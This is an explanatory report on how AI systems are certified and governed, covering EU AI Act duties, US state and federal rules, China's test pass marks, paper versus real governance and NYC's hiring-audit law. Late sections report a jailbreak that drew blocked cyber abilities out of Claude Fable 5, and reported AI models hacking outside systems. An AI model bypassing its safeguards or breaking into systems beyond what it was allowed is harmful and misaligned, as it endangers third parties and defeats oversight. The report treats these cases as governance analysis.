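The thresholds need more work, and Eide and Holt say they have not validated them empirically. For one middle level of autonomy, a robot must complete 400 supervised hours with at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one intervention in the whole period. A robot that needs help twice as often as the rule allows would still pass 41% of the time. To establish with 95% confidence that a robot meets the limit, the assessor would have to watch it for 1,200 hours without an intervention, three times as long as the proposal requires.

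## What must be certified under current law?

The vendor of the claims agent seeks a certificate because insurers want one, not because European law requires it. The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes insurance only where AI assesses risks or sets prices for people buying life or health cover. An agent that settles household-damage claims is not on the list, although it can wrongly refuse someone a €5,000 payment.

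A system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, according to draft European Commission guidelines summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. A provider cannot avoid the classification by having a person approve each decision or by splitting the work among linked agents, which the Commission would treat as one system.

Suppose the insurer adapts the claims agent to set prices for health insurance. This pricing agent is high-risk. Because the insurer changed the agent's purpose, it also becomes the agent's "provider", the party that must show that the agent complies.

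These duties have not started yet. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as pricing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lists late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures among the reasons for the new dates.

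### Resilience in Article 15

*Article 15* of the Act, reproduced on the European Commission's website, requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. It must also withstand outsiders who try to exploit its weaknesses, for example by corrupting its training data or designing inputs that cause mistakes.

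Article 15 covers most of the subjects in the claims agent's certificate but sets no figures for them, such as a minimum performance during an outage or a maximum recovery time. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as options, but a provider can comply without staging an outage. Its closest requirement to recovery is that providers have measures, "where appropriate", to detect, respond to and resolve attacks.

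Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. In the copy of the original Act held by AGORA, a database of AI laws, Article 9 requires tests before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined in advance. The provider must therefore set its own failure limit.

This gives the provider a reason to choose a lax limit. By the zero-failure bound, showing that a system meets a limit of 1 wrong price in 100 takes a hundredth of the testing needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000. An authority can object that the looser limit is not "appropriate", but the Act gives no figure it can cite.

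The Act allows a provider to test a high-risk system in real conditions before selling it. Such a trial is optional and can normally last up to six months. An authority must approve the plan, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The trial can reveal differences between how the system behaves under test and in use.

### Self-assessment and notified bodies

The insurer carries out the pricing agent's conformity assessment itself under Article 43. It checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, and confirms that the design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. In ISO/IEC's terms, this is a declaration, not a certification. The same procedure applies to AI that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or marks exams.

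Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, are the exception among the listed uses. Their providers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, which are European standards with a special legal status, or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has designated.

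A notified body has more power than most private certifiers. It can see the training and test data, demand further tests, and run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. If every other reasonable method fails, it can inspect the trained model, including its parameters. The certificate lasts at most four years for listed uses and five for products, which is a long time for software that may change every month, even with periodic audits.

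AI in a regulated product goes through that product's assessment procedure, which must include the AI requirements under the amended AI Act, as published on EUR-Lex. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. A manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps this option only if it also applies harmonised standards or Commission specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI. Machinery now has a separate route, under which the Commission will write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

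The Act's amended rules also help with the problem of a rented model. The pricing agent's provider and the developer of the agent's language model must agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider will get. The original vendor of the claims agent must disclose known failure modes and allow access for testing, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Breaching these duties can lead to a fine. However, the developer owes only the access the provider needs to comply, and a self-assessment based on documents may not require the model's weights.

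### Where the standards stand

If a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities must presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they have evidence to the contrary. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains how a standard gains this effect, called a "presumption of conformity". The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, then the Commission reviews it against the Act and, if satisfied, has it cited in the Official Journal.

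The Commission asked for standards in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, April 2025, and then a second in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. In their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two bodies announced exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including having a small group of experts finish the six most delayed drafts.

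By late October 2026, one standard, EN 18286, had completed the process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. EN 18286 specifies a quality management system for organisations that provide AI. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) notes that the standard supports Article 17 of the Act.

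The only finished standard, EN 18286, covers the company's procedures. Following it creates no presumption that a system meets Article 15 or any of the Act's other technical requirements. Even if the insurer followed the standard fully, it would still have to work out for itself what level of robustness is "appropriate" for a pricing agent.

The other standards were still drafts in October. The cybersecurity draft went to national members for comment in May, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026). The Serbian standards institute ISS lists a draft on accuracy and robustness, numbered EN 18229-2, on which comments closed in January. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg, gives the same number to a draft on transparency and lists no separate draft on robustness, so the drafters may have reorganised the series. The data sheet also lists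 a published international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. A provider can use its methods, but doing so brings no presumption of conformity until the EU adopts and cites the series.

The delay matters most for providers of biometric systems and for the product manufacturers that hope to assess their own products. Until the technical standards are available or the Commission issues its own specifications, both need a notified body. The insurer can assess its own system either way, but without standards it has less to measure the system against.

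### Changes and incidents after release

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This is similar to the FDA's change control plan for medical devices, except that no regulator approves the plan for the pricing agent. The insurer decides whether a new language model is a substantial modification and, if so, carries out the new assessment itself.

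Under the 2026 amendment, if the insurer puts the pricing agent into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The exemption for older systems spares companies from redoing old work, but it also gives an insurer a reason to postpone a redesign that would make its agent safer.

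Once the duties apply, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the first providers need them. The Act does not specify how many cases to check or what error rate should stop the system, so each provider has to set its own criteria for stopping it. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system no longer complies must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, and authorities can also order this. These rules provide a legal basis for certifying systems during deployment.

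Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, but within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Other serious incidents include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The definition excludes near misses. A pricing agent that systematically overcharges disabled customers could well qualify, but one whose ordinary errors rise tenfold might not, because the definition depends on the kind of harm and not on the rate of failure.

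Who receives the report depends on who built the system. If the same company developed both the general-purpose model and the system based on it, the Commission's AI Office is usually in charge. The Office also arranges any compulsory outside assessment of such a system, and notified bodies carry it out on the Office's behalf. The insurer pays to use another company's model, so it deals with a national authority.

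### State laws on frontier developers

American state laws on advanced AI apply mainly to the companies that train the largest models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to kill more than 50 people. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them.

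SB 53 does not require a developer to hire such evaluators. It requires reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Since a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to promise little. Publication gives it a reason to promise more, because customers and journalists can compare its promises with those of other companies.

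New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The financial-technology news site The Paypers reports that it requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Like an audit against ISO/IEC 42001, these audits can show that a company ran the tests it promised to run, but not how well a given model performs.

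None of the three laws covers the vendor of the claims agent, because the vendor has not trained a frontier model. They may cover the developer whose model the vendor rents, but wrong insurance payments are not the kind of catastrophe the frameworks address.

Two California bills from 2025 proposed rules for those who assess AI systems. In its original form, SB 813 allowed the state's attorney general to designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications, and gave certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injury or damage. AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. It also created a way for the public to report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill, in those versions, required developers to get certified.

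### Federal testing and bills

An executive order of June 2, 2026 provides for the US government to test new models up to 30 days before release. Unlike the state laws, it provides for an outside party to test the model itself before release. Developers take part voluntarily, and the government has not made the testing framework public. The result cannot serve as a certificate, however good the testing is, because a buyer who learns that a model was tested cannot tell what requirements it had to meet.

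Some members of Congress want to make testing compulsory. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme before release, or pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would also allow independent third-party assessments. The VET AI Act, a 2024 bill from Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito, would instead have NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators who verify developers' claims about their systems.

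### China's pass marks

China sets numerical pass marks for public generative AI services. Under a 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, the provider or an outside assessor asks the service at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from a larger bank. At least 90% of the answers must be free of prohibited content, which ranges from discrimination to state-banned political material. In further samples, the service must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment to register with the authorities.

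The paired refusal limits are well designed, since a service cannot pass by refusing everything. Meeting the 90% limit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the standard compares the raw score with the limit without allowing for chance. A service whose true rate is 89% would pass about one time in six.

The regimes compare as follows:

| Regime | What is assessed | By whom | When | Evidence | Consequence |
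|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, listed uses except biometrics (from December 2027) | System and the provider's quality management | Provider | Before release, and after a substantial modification | Documents, including the provider's own tests | Condition for lawful sale or use; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, biometrics (from December 2027) | The same | Notified body, unless the provider fully applies harmonised standards or Commission specifications | Before release, with later audits by the notified body | Documents, plus further tests and model access if needed | The same; the notified body can also withdraw its certificate |
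| EU AI Act, regulated products (from August 2028) | Product, including its AI | Manufacturer or notified body, depending on the product | Before release | Documents and tests | Condition for lawful sale |
| California SB 53 | Developer's safety framework; risks of new frontier models | Developer | At release, with incident reports afterwards | Documents | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
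| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developer's safety framework | Developer | Continuing duty, with incident reports | Documents | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Developer | Independent auditor | Every year | Audit | A developer that skips the audit breaks state law |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Model | Federal government | Up to 30 days before release | Tests under an unpublished framework | None for staying out |
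| China's standard for generative AI | Service | Provider or outside assessor | Before public launch | Random samples of test questions | Needed for registration |

### Does any law fix an acceptable failure rate?

Levy and Perl claim that the AI Act and comparable frameworks do not quantify acceptable risk. This is true of the AI Act and the three state laws but not of every major regime, because China's pass marks set a numerical limit. However, they allow one unacceptable answer in ten, a thousand times the error rate that the claims agent's certificate allows, and they measure prohibited content rather than mistakes in a task.

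European vehicle law is nearly a second exception. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles give 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative figure, but leave manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria. Demonstrating that rate by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or almost three and a half years for a fleet of 1,000 vehicles running day and night.

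### Should the law set a number?

A numerical limit makes it possible for a system to fail a requirement. Two competent assessors can disagree indefinitely about whether a pricing agent is "as resilient as possible", but they can test whether it gets more than 1 price in 1,000 wrong. A numerical limit also changes who decides how much harm is acceptable. Under the AI Act, the provider decides first, even though it pays for the tests and profits from the sales, while its customers bear the consequences of many of the errors.

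The uses on the Act's list range from exam marking to border control, and errors differ in seriousness even within one use, as the claims agent's €20 overpayments and €5,000 refusals show. This is an argument against a single rate for the whole Act, but not against separate limits for separate uses, like those aviation has for separate functions.

Another objection is that testing cannot verify very low failure rates, so a legal limit of 10⁻⁹ for AI would encourage assessors to certify systems without knowing whether they meet it. The objection is much weaker for a limit of 1 in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 tests without a failure to verify. A legislator could set numerical limits only where testing can verify them, and require backups, human approval or a narrower use elsewhere.

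Rates are also easy to manipulate. Suppose the pricing agent makes 10 errors in 10,000 new policies, or 1 in 1,000. If the insurer also has it handle 90,000 simple renewals, and it makes no errors on them, the rate falls to 1 in 10,000, although the same ten people still get a wrong price. A law that limits the error rate therefore needs to define the sample and set separate limits for groups of customers whose errors the average might hide.

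The best argument for the AI Act's vague wording is that it can keep up with technology. If the best pricing agents improve from 1 error in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, a provider that stays at the old level is arguably no longer "as resilient as possible". Under a fixed limit set at the old level, that provider would still comply until lawmakers amended the law. But an authority would still need evidence of what the best agents achieve, and few providers will volunteer that evidence.

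A workable compromise would be to make providers publish the thresholds they already have to define, along with the sampling method, number of tests and confidence bound. Regulators could then see what good systems achieve and set a maximum rate and a review date for each use. The unfinished standard on accuracy and robustness could specify how to take the sample and calculate the bound, even if its drafters cannot agree on a limit.

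## How does real governance differ from governance on paper?

Even if the law required the insurer to publish an error limit for its pricing agent, the insurer could keep using the agent as before when it exceeded the limit. The published limit would then be nominal governance, which means policies, roles, reports and certificates that exist whether or not they affect the system. Governance is real when a finding can and does change what the system is allowed to do. Both kinds produce much the same documents, so a buyer who reads only those can't tell which kind a vendor has.

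### Following one finding

An assessor can tell real governance from governance on paper by choosing one problem and tracing what happened to it. For example, the claims agent might have misread a handwritten invoice and refused a valid claim for €3,000.

| Question | Real governance | Governance on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Did the checks cover this kind of case? | The monthly random sample includes handwritten invoices | The sample comes only from typed claims |
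| Did anyone detect the error? | An adjuster settles the claim without seeing the agent's answer | The adjuster sees the agent's answer first and agrees with it |
| Did the news reach the right person? | The operations manager hears the same day | Someone adds a line to a spreadsheet for the quarterly committee |
| Did someone with authority act? | The manager stops the agent from settling such claims, and the software enforces this | The committee "notes" the error, but only the vendor can change the settings |
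| Did anyone check the result? | Adjusters test the corrected agent on fresh handwritten claims | The vendor reports a fix and the committee closes the item |

An error leads to a confirmed correction only if all five steps work, so the probabilities multiply:

$$P = p_{\text{covered}} \times p_{\text{detected}} \times p_{\text{passed on}} \times p_{\text{acted on}} \times p_{\text{checked}}$$

Each probability assumes that the steps before it have worked. If they are 95%, 80%, 90%, 30% and 90%, only 18% of errors lead to a confirmed correction. Monitoring that detects every covered error would raise this to 23%. Letting the manager restrict the agent without the committee's consent might double the fourth figure to 60%, which would raise the overall rate to 37%. But better monitoring is easier to buy and to show to an auditor.

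A decision to change nothing can count as acting on a finding. The manager may reasonably conclude that one misread invoice is within the agent's error limit, as long as the manager records the reason and could have decided otherwise. If fifty findings in a row lead to no change, the manager probably can't restrict the agent in practice.

The result also depends on where the assessor starts. The findings in the insurer's incident log have already been detected and passed on, so tracing them tests only the last two steps. To test the third step, the assessor can take 20 complaints that customer-service staff confirmed and check how many are in the log. If 15 are, the true share of confirmed complaints that reach the log is probably between 51% and 91%. To test the first two steps, or to test an insurer that has had no findings all year, the assessor needs to plant many kinds of errors.

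Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, similarly distinguish governance activity, such as committees and dashboards, from governance value, which is an improved ability to see, decide and correct. They distinguish both from reduced risk. They had GPT-5.5 play four roles at a lender, from senior executive to system owner, and apply NIST's risk-management framework to two AI systems and three difficult problems. Five runs of each combination gave 120 responses, which a language model then scored. Part of the score depends only on the weakest of four elements.

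The simulated staff generally managed to turn the framework into tasks for their own jobs. They had more trouble getting a concern to someone who could change something, and their success depended strongly on their role. The framework also suited a borrower-scoring model better than an assistant built into underwriters' daily work, and the claims agent is more like the assistant. These results come from a language model's simulation of a lender. Simons and Broniatowski say they did not aim to predict how real staff would behave, so the study helps to show where governance could fail but not how often it does.

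### Decoupling

The classic explanation for governance on paper comes from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in 1977 that organisations adopt formal structures partly because regulators, investors and customers expect them. A company with the expected committees and policies looks legitimate and wins contracts more easily, whether or not the committees help with the work. When following the formal rules would get in the way of that work, the organisation keeps the rules but works differently in practice, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. It also avoids close inspection, which would expose the gap. None of this requires dishonesty, since the members of an AI committee may sincerely believe that they control the claims agent.

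In 2012, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell divided decoupling into two kinds. In policy–practice decoupling, people don't follow the rule. In means–ends decoupling, they follow it, but the rule does little to achieve its purpose.

A certificate can fail because staff skip the required checks or because the checks miss errors. Suppose the certificate for an insurer's AI claims agent depends on adjusters checking 1,000 random claims a month, and the agent's error rate has risen to 1 in 1,000. In a busy month the adjusters check only 200 claims but sign a form recording 1,000. Their chance of seeing at least one error drops from 63% to 18%. At another insurer, adjusters check all 1,000, but the software shows them the agent's answer first, and they recognise only one wrong payment in ten. Their chance of seeing an error is under 10%, lower than at the insurer that skipped most of its checks.

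An auditor can catch the first insurer by comparing its records with the rule. The second would pass any compliance audit, and only measuring results, such as the share of planted errors that adjusters catch, would expose the problem. Bromley and Powell thought that means–ends decoupling was becoming more common because demands for accountability lead organisations to carry out and document more procedures whose effects are hard to measure.

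### Controls that work over time

Auditors of computer services have long distinguished a control that is well designed from one that has worked over a period. Companies that buy cloud software often ask the supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the supplier's controls over security and sometimes over areas like availability and privacy. A Type I report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. A Type II report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months, and describes the auditor's tests and their results.

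To check the rule that the claims agent may not pay more than €5,000, an auditor preparing a Type I report would confirm that the payment software has a suitable limit. For a Type II report, the auditor would also test whether the limit was in force throughout the period, and might discover that an employee had switched it off for nine days in April. A Type II report is therefore much better evidence against policy–practice decoupling.

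Even a clean Type II report provides limited evidence. If the auditor examines a daily control on 25 randomly chosen days and finds no failure, the zero-failure bound rules out only failure rates above 11%. A quarterly review takes place only twice in six months, so the auditor has at most two instances to examine. If no alarm goes off, the rule for suspending the agent never operates, and the auditor has nothing to test unless the insurer runs a drill.

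A Type II report is less useful for addressing means–ends decoupling, because the auditor judges the controls against general criteria, none of which sets an error limit for insurance payments. As with an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, the organization can pass even if a manager reviews the error rate on schedule but never changes anything.

### New York City's Local Law 144

The best-documented example of compulsory AI audits comes from hiring. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools to choose candidates unless an independent auditor has examined the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

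The auditor compares groups by race and sex using an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are selected, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, and the city tells employers in its guidance that they need not act on the result, as National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes. The law therefore does not require the fourth step of the test, action by someone with authority.

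For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 (5%) had posted an audit.

The other 95% had not necessarily broken the law. An employer is exempt if it gives the tool's score no more weight than some other criterion and does not use the score to overrule other conclusions. The employer itself judges whether it meets these conditions, so two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. The team wrote to employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but cannot identify those that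 don't.

The audits that employers publish may be unusually favourable. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the sample were below 0.8. Yet auditors in a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold an unfavourable audit. The penalty for ignoring the law is at most $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 a year, while a published audit that suggests discrimination could help somebody win much more in a lawsuit.

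For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier result because each audit contains several ratios, and one below 0.8 is enough for the audit to be counted.

Their more serious criticism is that an audit can follow the rules and still reveal little about bias. The rules let employers pool their data, so a company can publish an audit that includes none of its own applicants. They also allow test data when there are too few real records, and some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Such scores can't show how the tool treats anyone.

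Missing information is the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. If $s$ of the $n$ known applicants in a group were selected and $x$ applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere in the range

$$\frac{s}{n+x} \le \text{selection rate} \le \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9. Another 20 applicants did not give their sex. The ratio falls to 0.75 if all 20 were women the tool rejected, and rises to 1.08 if all 20 were women it selected. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, which assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to a single group. They admit this is unlikely. When they instead divided the unknown applicants among the groups in the same proportions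 as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

The city's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. If DCWP handled complaints as it handled those reviews, about 25 of every 100 well-founded telephone complaints would reach it, and it would confirm one or two.

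Both kinds of decoupling are visible here. One is a failure to follow the rules. DCWP had a formal workbook for enforcement and could consult the city's technology office, but the Comptroller found that it did not use the workbook or consult the office when it decided on possible violations. The audits based on random numbers show the other kind, in which auditors comply without producing useful information.

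Enforcement may be improving. DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) says the department has a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools. The city's control of its own AI has similar gaps. A separate Comptroller audit, described in Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), found that the city had a steering committee and official definitions of AI, but that some risk assessments were voluntary and agencies reported their own tools. If an agency doesn't report a tool, the committee may never learn of it.

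### Can more rules mean less control?

Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, goes further than Meyer and Rowan. On their account, paper governance may simply have no effect on the work. Frimpong argues that adding rules can actively reduce an organisation's control over its AI, in four ways:

- **Fragmented authority.** Legal, compliance, risk and technical departments each acquire a share of the decision, and nobody owns it.
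- **Symbolic expansion.** The organisation adds visible bodies, such as an ethics committee without a veto.
- **Externalised control.** The organisation remains accountable for a system that its vendor can change and it cannot.
- **Authority paralysis.** Overlapping procedures leave people unable or unwilling to intervene.

For example, suppose five departments must each approve a restriction on the claims agent in turn, and each takes two days. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the agent would make about 33 more wrong payments in those ten days. With a single responsible manager, or an automatic limit in the software, it would make hardly any.

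Frimpong argues from earlier theory about what could happen, does not test the propositions, and calls them exploratory. A survey that found weaker control in heavily regulated companies would not settle whether this argument is correct, because regulators concentrate on systems that are already hard to control. Better evidence would come from timing how long similar companies take to restrict a faulty system, before and after a new rule that applies to only some of them.

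Some rules have the opposite effect. For example, the AI Act's duty to correct or withdraw a non-compliant system gives a manager who wants to stop the pricing agent a stronger case against colleagues who want to keep selling. The hypothesis is more plausible for rules that add another reviewer than for rules that give a named person the power and duty to act.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine describes its four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

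1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

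The accord is better designed than Local Law 144. It covers detection, reporting, action by people with authority and a check afterwards, whereas the city's law requires nothing after publication. But the accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores it and no standard for the auditors' work, though the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. He was also considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety but named no members, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

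The accord's fourth layer depends on directors being willing to overrule executives. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If the report is right, people at OpenAI had noticed a problem and reported it, but the process failed at the fourth step. A board committee could have helped only if the warnings had reached it and it had been willing to delay a product.

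### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Three months earlier, the US government had restricted access to two AI models without any published standard. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that on 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring government permission before any foreign national, anywhere, could use its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order did not mention American users, but it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company said it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern.

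The concern was a jailbreak that could give users of Fable 5 some of the cyber abilities its safeguards were meant to block. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon found it. Anthropic described the technique as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. TechCentral adds that in one case the model wrote code to exploit a flaw.

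The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again in late June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 the next day. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that, besides offering new filters, Anthropic promised the government access to models before release and began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

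This was real governance by the five-step test, and few private audits can provide evidence of the same steps. Amazon detected a problem, and the news reached officials with the power to act. They restricted the model and analysed Anthropic's changes before lifting the restriction.

Nobody outside the negotiations could tell which requirement Fable 5 had failed or which it later met. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written by someone who had worked on AI policy in the same White House, argued that even the administration did not seem to know what a company must do to release such a model. The essay predicted that the government would refuse every general release until it had a standard. Fable 5 returned within days, contrary to that prediction, but other developers could not tell from its return which safeguards would be enough for them.

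A published threshold would also have let outsiders judge the decision. Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments" (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). If OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, as Anthropic said, a consistent rule would have restricted it too, unless the models differed in a relevant way. The government may have had a good reason to keep the technique secret, since a published jailbreak helps attackers, but that reason does not apply to publishing the level of danger that triggers a withdrawal. The R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that officials could use the same power against any company that became "inconvenient", according to TechCentral.

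The order also affected products whose vendors had done nothing wrong. If the claims agent had run on Fable 5 with no backup model, it would have stopped for about 18 days. It would have lost 43,200 percentage-point-hours, 108 times what its certificate allows. An assessor should therefore check that the backup model does not depend on the same permission as the main one. In June, Anthropic's other models stayed available, but a broader order might also stop a backup from the same developer.

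### The case for paper

The Fable 5 case is also an argument for writing things down. The Comptroller could compare one reported problem with 17 because Local Law 144 and its rules specify what employers must publish. Nobody can do the same for the June order because there is no text to compare it with. Similarly, researchers could find the weaknesses in 116 bias audits only because employers had posted the audits.

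People can also use a document for purposes its drafters did not require. New York State amended its human rights law in December 2025 to state expressly that a practice with a discriminatory effect can be unlawful even without intent to discriminate. National Law Review warns that using a hiring tool is risky when data show such an effect. An employer that posts a poor audit and changes nothing may satisfy the city and still lose in court. This risk gives employers another reason not to publish, so a law that relies on publication must also penalize employers that don't publish.

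Written commitments can also become binding, as large developers' own safety frameworks have under California's SB 53. The White House Accord says its measures might eventually become laws or regulations, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord "a start". Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, was more sceptical about an earlier proposal for voluntary model testing. He told reporters that voluntary compliance makes the outcome "only a suggestion, not a standard", and that international bodies such as the Basel banking committee succeeded because non-compliance had real consequences (remarks carried by TechCentral).

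Governance documents can do harm when readers mistake them for actual control. One vendor of hiring software said its bias audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but Gerchick and colleagues found that the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. An employer that believed the vendor's claim would have less reason to examine its own results.

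A written commitment is most useful when outsiders can tell whether someone has broken it. The accord's signatories could name their auditors by a fixed date and publish how many serious findings remained uncorrected after 90 days. The insurer could replace its promise to "take appropriate action" on errors with one to suspend the claims agent within an hour of the second confirmed error in a 3,000-claim check. The records would then show whether the insurer had done so.

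## Who should certify, and who should pay?

If the insurer promises to suspend the claims agent after a second confirmed error, someone outside the company still has to check that it does. The company being assessed usually chooses and pays the assessor, so an assessor who finds serious faults may lose a customer.

### The payment conflict

Suppose the claims agent's true error rate is 1 in 1,000, ten times its limit, and its vendor can hire any of ten accredited assessors. The vendor asks around and picks one known for easy approvals. If the agent passes, the assessor expects to keep the vendor as a client for ten years, at a profit of €50,000 a year. If it fails, the vendor takes its business to another assessor. A false pass hurts the assessor only if somebody later traces the wrong payments to a bad assessment.

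Let $F$ be the future profit that depends on a pass, $q$ the chance that a false pass comes to light, and $D$ what the assessor then loses. An assessor who cared only about money would report honestly if

$$qD > F$$

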